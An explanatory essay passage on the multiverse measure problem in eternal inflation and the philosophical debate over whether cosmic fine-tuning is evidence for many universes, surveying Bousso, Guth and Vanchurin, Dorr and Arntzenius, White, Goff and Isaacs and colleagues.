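Because of a puzzle about black holes, some physicists conclude that present theories are reliable only within the region accessible to one observer. Many physicists believe that the information in whatever falls into a black hole also comes out in its radiation. There would then seem to be two copies of the same quantum state, which quantum theory forbids, but no single observer could ever see both. In eternal inflation, the infinities come from adding up regions that no single observer can reach.

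The rule predicts that observers should live at about the time when the energy of empty space begins to dominate the expansion, as we do. A flat prior favours large cosmological constants, but once the expansion speeds up, matter leaves the patch exponentially fast. Barnes and colleagues found that this effect accounts for the rule's agreement with observation.

*Boundary definition of a multiverse measure* (2010) reports that an older version of the rule fails to give this prediction when matter forms clumps, because the mass inside the patch then no longer falls quickly. A newer version averages over a different set of patches, very few of which contain any structure at late times, and appears to restore the prediction.

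There are other difficulties:

- The result depends on where the path starts. The usual remedy is to start it in the longest-lived vacuum with positive energy.
- A path that enters a vacuum with zero energy can go on forever, and its patch can then contain infinitely many observers. Raphael Bousso's original proposal simply excludes such paths.
- *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2009) says that the comparison with black holes is most convincing where inflation is eternal, so the rule might apply only to vacua with positive energy.

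Freivogel reports that both the causal patch and scale factor rules strongly tend to predict a negative cosmological constant, but the observed one is positive. He sees clear hints of a conflict, though the theory is too uncertain to establish one. Both rules would also predict that we are Boltzmann brains if even one vacuum in the landscape decayed more slowly than it produced them.

### A probability that time will end

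Every cut-off of this kind interrupts some lives. Bousso and colleagues imagine observers who are born just before their watches show 1 o'clock and die just after 2 o'clock. For some of them, the cut-off falls between the two times. If probabilities are ratios of the events counted, then seeing 2 o'clock is less probable than seeing 1 o'clock, and some observers never reach 2 o'clock.

One might expect this problem to disappear as the cut-off moves later, but it does not:

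1. At late times, the number of births before time *t* grows as *e*<sup>*γt*</sup>, where *γ* is about 3 for scale factor time.
2. If every life lasts for a time Δ*t*, everyone who died before *t* was born before *t* − Δ*t*.
3. Deaths are therefore a fraction *e*<sup>−*γ*Δ*t*</sup> of births.
4. The cut-off interrupts the remaining fraction, 1 − *e*<sup>−*γ*Δ*t*</sup>, however late it comes.

If *γ* is 3, an observer has an even chance of reaching the cut-off within 0.23 units of scale factor time, or about 3.3 billion years from now. For the causal patch, the corresponding time is 3.7 billion years. Under the proper time rule, an observer would almost certainly reach the cut-off within the next second, so our continued existence is further evidence against that rule.

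Bousso and colleagues take these figures literally. To the objection that the cut-off is only a device for sampling a larger multiverse, they reply that the larger multiverse has no well-defined ratios to sample, so the cut-off defines the ensemble and the interrupted lives belong to it. They add that anyone certain that time cannot end must reject one of three assumptions: that inflation is eternal, that a purely geometric cut-off defines the probabilities, or that probabilities are relative frequencies among the events left after the cut-off.

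In *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, Guth and Vanchurin (2011) reject the literal reading of the cut-off. Mathematicians define the whole numbers by a rule for getting from each number to the next, without cutting off the list. Laws of physics could similarly define an infinite multiverse step by step. The cut-off would then be used only to compare numbers of events, and it would disappear when the limit was taken.

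This view has an odd consequence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you sleep for one hour or eleven, and the number of people who do this doubles every hour. Among those who wake before the cut-off, short sleepers outnumber long sleepers by 2<sup>10</sup> (1,024) to one. Bousso and colleagues can say that many long sleepers never woke, so waking up is evidence that your sleep was short. Guth and Vanchurin hold that everyone wakes, and accept a "time-delay bias" towards results that arrive sooner.

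With scale factor time, a delay of one year would change the odds by only about two parts in ten billion, so no experiment could detect it. The example still shows that these ratios are not chances in the ordinary sense, because the cut-off makes short sleeps more common in the count without changing what happens to any sleeper. Anyone who kept records of a thousand such sleepers until all had woken would find about 500 who had slept for eleven hours.

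### Looking for the right measure

Freivogel hopes to derive a measure from quantum gravity. String theorists can describe universes with a negative cosmological constant exactly, using a theory without gravity on the boundary of spacetime. Some physicists are looking for a similar theory on the far-future boundary of eternal inflation. Ignoring very small details on that boundary would correspond to ignoring very late events inside spacetime, which would provide a cut-off. One rule derived this way is equivalent to the causal patch, although the two started from different ideas.

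That agreement is encouraging, but nobody has worked out the boundary theory. Freivogel acknowledges that different ways of ignoring small details give different cut-offs. In an ordinary field theory, physicists would consider any quantity that depends on this choice meaningless. He points to evidence that the boundary theory is not an ordinary one and might have a smallest scale built in.

Other physicists test measures by their predictions, which is how they came to reject the proper time rule. Freivogel argues that such tests are possible even though we can observe only one pocket universe, because cosmologists already test theories that give only probabilities for the broadest patterns in the microwave background, which they can measure only once. This is a fair argument for a theory that includes its own probabilities, but eternal inflation needs a separate measure to supply them, so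 a failed prediction may count against the measure, the theory or both.

For that reason, the physicist Paul Steinhardt, who first found that inflation could be eternal, calls the measure an "ad hoc addition" and asks what the point of inflation is if it makes no firm predictions. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the measure problem "the greatest crisis facing physics today" and suspects that physics will have to give up infinite space and time.

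### Whether probability applies at all

In *Eternal Inflation*, the philosopher John Norton (2018) argues that there is no unique probability measure. He thinks we can still reason about pocket universes using a weaker logic without probabilities.

A fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number shows why probabilities fail. Swapping the numbers on its tickets should make no difference to the chances. The even numbers can be paired one to one with the multiples of ten, and both sets leave out infinitely many tickets, so they should be equally likely to contain the winner. But the even and odd numbers would then each need a probability of one half, while the ten sets of numbers with the same last digit, including the multiples of ten, would each need one tenth. No probability distribution satisfies both requirements. The winner is still more likely to be outside any finite list of tickets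 than on it, but this is little help with pocket universes, because there are infinitely many like ours and infinitely many unlike ours.

In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016), the philosophers Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius reject the rule that swapping makes no difference. They imagine an endless plain of black and white houses arranged like a chessboard, with one person locked inside each. Someone who has never seen the outside of their house should surely think it equally likely to be black or white. One can list the houses so that only every third one is black, but such a list makes ever larger leaps across the plain. Counting in ever larger circles is much simpler and gives one half.

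The two arguments concern different kinds of collection, since houses have positions while lottery tickets have no arrangement that matters. Like houses, pocket universes are arranged in spacetime, so Norton's rule seems too strict for them. But several simple ways of using that arrangement give different results.

Dorr and Arntzenius recommend averaging the answers when different ways of counting disagree, with more weight on simpler rules. For example, houses on an endless road might stand 100 metres apart west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. If you count the houses within equal distances of the wall, the probability that you live in the west is 100/101. If you count equal numbers of houses in each direction, it is one half. Giving the two rules equal weight makes the probability about 75 per cent.

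Dorr and Arntzenius would treat multiverse measures in the same way. Suppose the proper time and scale factor rules each get half the weight, and the first gives our observations a probability of practically zero while the second gives them 5 per cent. The average is 2.5 per cent, so the failure of the proper time rule only halves the probability of our observations under eternal inflation. After we take the observations into account, the scale factor rule has nearly all the weight. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that the measure problem is no reason to disbelieve in infinitely many universes. They would change their minds if every simple measure made our observations extremely improbable.

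Dorr and Arntzenius give the best account of how someone could reason about an infinite multiverse without knowing the correct measure. The resulting probabilities are credences, and the weights come from judgments about simplicity. Dorr and Arntzenius see no reason to believe in a further fact about which measure holds in nature. Their account therefore still needs the kind of judgment that a real ensemble of universes was supposed to replace.

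According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Chris Smeenk doubts that the measure problem can be solved. Any solution has to add something to the theory, and it is hard to see what could justify the addition except its agreement with what we already observe.

The philosopher Simon Friederich warns in *Testing Multiverse Theories* (2021) that researchers can exploit this freedom without meaning to. They choose a measure and a physical proxy for the number of observers, such as the mass of stars. Suppose there are five reasonable options for each, and each of the 25 combinations has a 5 per cent chance of matching observation by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one combination matches is 72 per cent. Friederich therefore thinks we are unlikely to find strong evidence for any particular multiverse theory. He thinks theories in which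 all the universes are alike in many ways would be the easiest to test, but they do less to explain why our constants have the values they do.

Dorr and Arntzenius call the same practice of discarding failed measures and trying new ones "science at its best". Their method guards against the bias if cosmologists fix the weights before anyone calculates the predictions. But cosmologists have usually proposed new measures after learning which predictions the old ones got wrong, and they have no agreed scale of simplicity, so Friederich's warning applies to much of the existing work.

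### The question in 2025 and 2026

The measure problem remains unsolved (Janssen 2026, *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*), and *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) lists it among the problems that weaken inflation's predictive power.

Some researchers continue to weight regions by volume. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) studies models that physicists use to explain how black holes might have formed in the early universe. It finds that eternal inflation in these models produces two kinds of universe besides the expected one. It weights each kind by the volume that can support life. It reports that most measures lead to similar conclusions, and that the measure problem is milder here because every region ends in the same vacuum. Even so, the kind of universe we should expect to live in depends on one's view of that problem.

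*Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) sets the measure problem aside and considers universes that are enormous but finite. It argues that you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers, each taken at a particular moment, who have exactly your beliefs about themselves and their surroundings. If a theory is correct, this policy maximizes the expected share of observers who predict correctly. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo expect their method to apply to infinite universes once physicists adopt a measure. *Against Self-Location* (2024) denies that rationality requires you to consider yourself equally likely to be any of these observers, and suggests that this may undermine some reasoning about multiverses.

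Even in the finite case, people who accept some form of indifference disagree about the probabilities. Freivogel imagines that God tosses a fair coin and makes one Earth if heads, or two Earths far apart if tails. He thinks the probability that a second Earth exists is two thirds, and so would Azhar and colleagues, who weight each possible universe by its number of matching observers. Dorr and Arntzenius would say one half, because they think it unreasonable to favour a hypothesis just for containing more observers. No cut-off could settle this disagreement, because the example has at most two Earths and a known chance for each outcome.

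## Whether fine-tuning is evidence for other universes

Freivogel's example of the two Earths raises the question of whether your existence is evidence that there are more places like the one you live in. Many physicists and philosophers make a similar inference from fine-tuning, arguing that a single universe would have been very unlikely to allow life, so there are probably many universes.

A distribution over possible universes can give the probability that any one universe allows life, but it cannot by itself show how many universes exist. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), points out that the other universes must be real, not merely possible, for a selection effect to explain why observers find themselves in the rare universe that allows life.

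### The argument and its two readings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument in Bayesian form. It compares how probable it is that at least one universe has the right constants for life if there are many universes with different constants, and if there is only one. Suppose that each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of allowing life, independently of the others. If there are 10,000 universes, the probability that at least one of them allows life is

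1 − 0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.99995

With only one universe it is 0.001, so the Bayes factor is about 1,000 in favour of many universes.

But we also know that *this* universe allows life, and the probability of that seems to be 0.001 however many others there are.

| Evidence | Probability with one universe | Probability with 10,000 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some universe allows life | 0.001 | 0.99995 | About 1,000 |
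| This universe allows life | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The figure of 0.001 depends on a prior over the constants, but people who agree on the prior still disagree about which row describes our evidence.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that there have probably been many rolls that evening. The probability of at least one double six in 100 rolls is 94 per cent. But the roll the gambler saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six whether it was the first or the hundredth. Hacking called the gambler's mistake the inverse gambler's fallacy.

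Hacking aimed his objection at John Wheeler's idea of an endless sequence of universes, each of which collapses and bounces into the next with new constants. He made an exception for the theory that all possible universes exist, because that theory entails that a universe like ours exists. Bostrom finds this exception hard to defend, since a long enough sequence also makes a universe like ours practically certain. Roger White developed Hacking's objection in 2000 and applies it to every kind of multiverse.

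White relies on the requirement of total evidence, which forbids replacing a specific piece of evidence with a vaguer one. Hacking had illustrated the point with a strong swimmer who drowns in Lake Ontario while a hurricane batters the Gulf of Mexico. It follows that he drowned in either the lake or the Gulf, and a hurricane would explain that vaguer fact well. But anyone who knows he drowned in the lake has no reason to blame the hurricane. White thinks people who infer a multiverse make the same mistake when they replace "this universe allows life" with "some universe allows life".

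### Waiting for the right throw

P. J. McGrath replied in 1988 that Hacking's gambler could have walked in on any roll, whereas we could not have found ourselves in a universe without life. In his version, the casino calls the gambler in only when someone rolls a double six. Her chance of being called in is 1 in 36 if there is one roll and 94 per cent if there are 100, so being called in favours 100 rolls by about 34 to one.

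White answers that McGrath's casino differs from our situation because any double six would bring the gambler in, whereas life in some other universe would not have brought us into existence. That universe would have had its own inhabitants, and ours might have stayed empty. The cases would match only if we had been spirits waiting for any suitable universe to appear. White prefers a case in which each of several sleepers has a partner who rolls two dice once and wakes her only for a double six. When one sleeper, Jane, wakes, she learns that her own partner rolled a double six, and the chance of that was 1 in 36 however many other pairs there were.

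Goff, in *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, reports the common complaint that Jane, in this example, exists before the dice roll, whereas we did not exist before our universe. In his own version, Jane learns that the doctor who carried out her mother's IVF treatment rolled dice and fertilised the egg only because they showed a double six. She would be wrong to conclude that many other doctors had done the same with other eggs. She could reasonably conclude that her own doctor had rolled many times for the same egg, if that was possible. But Goff says this would correspond to one universe that had many attempts at its constants, not to many universes.

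Goff's example answers the complaint, but it assumes that Jane's egg would have had its one chance no matter how many other doctors were rolling dice. The corresponding assumption about universes is that ours would have had its one chance at life even if it had been the only universe.

Peter Epstein makes a related point against White. He says that we were not spirits waiting for any suitable universe, but neither were we spirits watching this particular one and hoping it would suit us. He concludes that the requirement of total evidence is wrong for cases of this kind. Paul Draper, and separately Martin Barrett and Elliott Sober, defended the requirement against him in 2020, and Goff finds Draper's defence convincing. Supporters of the multiverse may not need to give up the requirement. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, accept what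 White says about the requirement and still conclude that our evidence supports many universes.

### Would our universe have existed anyway?

Bostrom argues that White treats universes unequally. White agrees that "some universe allows life" supports a multiverse, but he thinks the support disappears once we learn that the universe is ours. If so, learning that it was any other universe would have to increase the support. Bostrom sees nothing special about our universe that could justify the difference.

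White could justify it if our universe exists on both hypotheses. Any other universe with life would then exist in addition to ours, which would prove that there is more than one. This justification works only if a single universe, had there been just one, would certainly have been ours.

Some philosophers reject that assumption. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* describes a model by Darren Bradley in which a coin toss decides whether an urn holds one ball or two. Further tosses decide whether each ball is small or large, and a small ball represents a universe with life. The drawing procedure can pick out only a small ball, so it succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is one ball and 3/4 if there are two. Drawing a small ball therefore raises the probability of two balls from 50 to 60 per cent. *The Fine-Tuning Argument* objects that the second ball should go into a separate urn, because we can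 draw only from our own universe. Bradley answers that our universe is more likely to exist if there are many universes.

In Graham Oppy's example, a million different universes are equally possible. If only one exists, the chance that it is ours is one in a million. If 10,000 exist, the chance that ours is among them is 10,000 times greater. Our universe's existence would therefore favour the larger number by 10,000 to one.

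This means the evidence for a multiverse does not depend on life. Bostrom notes that a universe containing only chaotic light would also be more likely to exist if there were many universes, so its existence would support a multiverse just as well. Cory Juhl, whose argument is similar to Oppy's, accepts that fine-tuning for life has no special role in the argument.

Goff also objects that there is no limit to how many different universes might have existed. If there are infinitely many possibilities, the chance that ours is among any finite number of real universes is zero, whether that number is one or 10,000. But whether there are a million possible universes or a trillion, ours is 10,000 times as likely to be among 10,000 real universes as to be the only one. Removing the limit leaves this ratio undefined, as it does with the ranges of constants that allow life, so it does not show that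 the two hypotheses make our universe equally likely. Goff's other objection, that such an argument would succeed whatever our universe was like, is harder to answer.

### Whether our universe could have had other constants

The comparison with dice assumes that our universe could have had different constants, just as a roll could have come up differently. Rodney Holder denied this in 2002. If having these constants is part of what makes a universe ours, a universe with other constants would have been a different universe. Our universe then exists if and only if some universe has these constants, which is more likely if there are many universes. Neil Manson and Michael Thrush claimed only that Hacking and White had not ruled this out.

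Goff argues that supporters of eternal inflation combined with string theory cannot use this defence. Many philosophers hold that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. Goff thinks a pocket universe is similarly tied to the region of inflating space it came from. The random processes that settled the constants in our region could have gone differently, and our universe would then have existed without life.

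He considers two ways to avoid this conclusion:

- If the constants alone made a universe the one it is, two pocket universes in different places with the same constants would be one and the same universe, which is absurd.
- If the constants and the region were both essential, the region could not simply have turned into our universe, as an embryo turns into an adult. A new thing would have had to come into existence when the constants settled. Goff sees no reason to believe this except to escape White's objection.

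Goff's account of pocket universes is plausible, and it removes Holder's defence for anyone who accepts that theory. But it concerns what could have happened to the region that became our universe. What we should believe also depends on our evidence about which region is ours, and the inhabitants of a universe cannot tell from inside it which region they are in.

### From chances to credences

Isaacs and colleagues use this difference to question White's figure of 0.001, the chance that a particular universe would allow life. A person's credence can differ from that chance when they do not know which universe they are talking about.

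Suppose there are either one or two universes, each with an independent 0.001 chance of containing life, and each labelled on the outside where nobody inside can read it. Let "Beta" name Universe One if it contains life or is the only universe, and Universe Two otherwise. If there is one universe, the probability that Beta contains life is 0.001. If there are two, Beta contains life whenever either of them does, so the probability is 0.001999. Learning that Beta contains life therefore favours two universes by almost two to one, even though Beta is a particular universe whose chance of life was 0.001.

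"Our universe" may not work exactly like "Beta", and Isaacs and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their point is that White has to show that it doesn't. They suggest working instead with evidence such as "I am in a universe that contains life", and they compare precise versions of three rules that came up in the debate over Boltzmann brains:

- **Compartmentalised conditionalisation** judges a hypothesis by the probability that at least one observer has your evidence. This is the rule that Hartle and Srednicki favoured.
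- **Self-indication** judges it by the expected number of observers who have your evidence.
- **Self-sampling** judges it by the expected share of observers who have your evidence, and counts the share as zero if there are no observers.

In their simple model, each universe has at most one observer. If *p* is the chance that a universe has an observer, *q* the chance that an observer has your evidence, and *n* the number of universes, the Bayes factors for *n* universes against one are

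[1 − (1 − *pq*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*pq*, *n*, and [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*p*

in the same order. For 10,000 universes, the formulas give these values:

| Rule | Every universe has life | One in 1,000 has life |
|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalised, *q* = 1/4 | 4 | About 3,700 |
| Compartmentalised, *q* = one in a billion | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Self-indication | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Self-sampling | 1 | About 1,000 |

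In the right-hand column, all three rules favour many universes, contrary to White. But self-sampling is the only rule under which the support comes entirely from the rarity of life. Self-indication gives the same support even if every universe has life. The compartmentalised rule gives almost the same support in that case, when the evidence is as detailed as a real person's.

White had noticed this about self-indication and counted it against the rule. He also thought that rarer life would weaken the support, but Isaacs and colleagues show that it would not, because it reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor on both hypotheses and so leaves the ratio at *n*.

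The compartmentalised rule and self-indication also make everyday experience extremely strong evidence for other universes. Isaacs and colleagues imagine reading a 410-page book of random letters. The chance that anyone would read exactly that text is tiny if there is one universe, but nearly 10<sup>100</sup> times higher if there are 10<sup>100</sup> universes. By the compartmentalised rule, reading the book would raise the probability of such a multiverse from one in a million to near certainty, a kind of result they call unsettling.

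Self-sampling avoids that result but has its own strange consequence. Suppose only the Earth has life, and a device has a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth in the year 2200. If the device fails, humanity will last a billion years and spread through the universe, and you are among a tiny minority of very early people. Self-sampling therefore makes you almost certain that the device will work. The rule also needs a reference class, which raises the difficulties already seen with Boltzmann brains.

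### Two theorems

Since each rule has serious problems, Isaacs and colleagues ask whether a better one might agree with White. They prove that it could not if it meets four conditions:

1. What each universe is like is independent of the others and of how many there are.
2. Universes that are exact duplicates give their inhabitants the same evidence.
3. If two possible worlds have inhabited universes that match in evidence, your evidence favours neither world, however many empty universes each contains.
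4. You are certain that there is at least one observer.

Their first theorem is that any such rule favours *n* universes over one as long as *n* is less than 1/*p*, which is 1,000 in our example. For example, if there are two universes, the probability that exactly one has life is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.001998, compared with 0.001 for a lone universe. By the third condition, the extra empty universe makes no difference to the evidence, so the evidence favours two universes over one by a factor of at least 1.998.

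Half of the 0.001998 comes from cases where our universe has life and the other doesn't, and half from the reverse. White would discard the second half because our universe is lifeless in those cases, which leaves 0.000999. Adding the one in a million chance that both universes have life brings the total back to 0.001, so a second universe doesn't raise the probability. Isaacs and colleagues keep both halves because the inhabitants would have the same evidence either way. They have the better case here, since we can pick out our universe only as the one we are in, and the inhabitants of the other universe would pick out theirs in the same way.

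The first theorem does not cover 10,000 universes. The probability that exactly one of them has life is only about 0.00045, less than the 0.001 for a lone universe, so the same argument no longer works. The second theorem covers any finite number but needs a further assumption, which is that if every universe had life, our evidence would not favour there being only one. The Bayes factor is then at least

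[1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]/*p*

or about 1,000 in our example, as it was for "some universe allows life". Isaacs and colleagues admit that the further assumption can fail. Under self-sampling, for instance, it fails if our universe has far fewer observers than an inhabited universe normally would.

They also call the first condition an idealisation. The universes in current physical theories are not completely separate, and a God who wanted at least one inhabited universe might make life much more likely in a lone universe than in one of many. The theorems also take *p* as given and compare one universe with a finite number, whereas eternal inflation produces infinitely many.

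### Other defences and the prior odds

*Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* (Saad 2024) also rejects White's objection, using a distinction between ideal and non-ideal evidential support. It starts with a simple model and adds features of our real situation that the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ruyant (2025) as another recent defender of the inference. *Planetary fine-tuning, cosmological fine-tuning, and the multiverse* (Saad 2025) compares the universe with the Earth, whose properties also seem to fall in a narrow range that suits life. Astronomers can observe other planets, so they do not have to infer them from the Earth's apparent fine-tuning.

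Even a Bayes factor of 1,000 makes a multiverse probable only if its prior odds are better than about 1 in 1,000. Juhl doubts that anyone can justify such a prior without using evidence that already implies that the universe allows life. Using that evidence in the prior would count it twice. Physical reasons to believe in inflation and string theory might supply the prior, but people would have to assess those reasons as if they did not know that life exists.

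Friederich suggests that the question may have no determinate answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view is that our situation differs so much from casinos and other cases with agreed answers that the usual standards of rationality may not settle it. The theorems count against his doubt about the direction of the evidence, at least for anyone who accepts their conditions. His doubt about the strength of the evidence is more convincing. Even with *p* and *n* fixed, the rarity of life changes our confidence by a factor of about 1,000 under self-sampling and not at all under self-indication.
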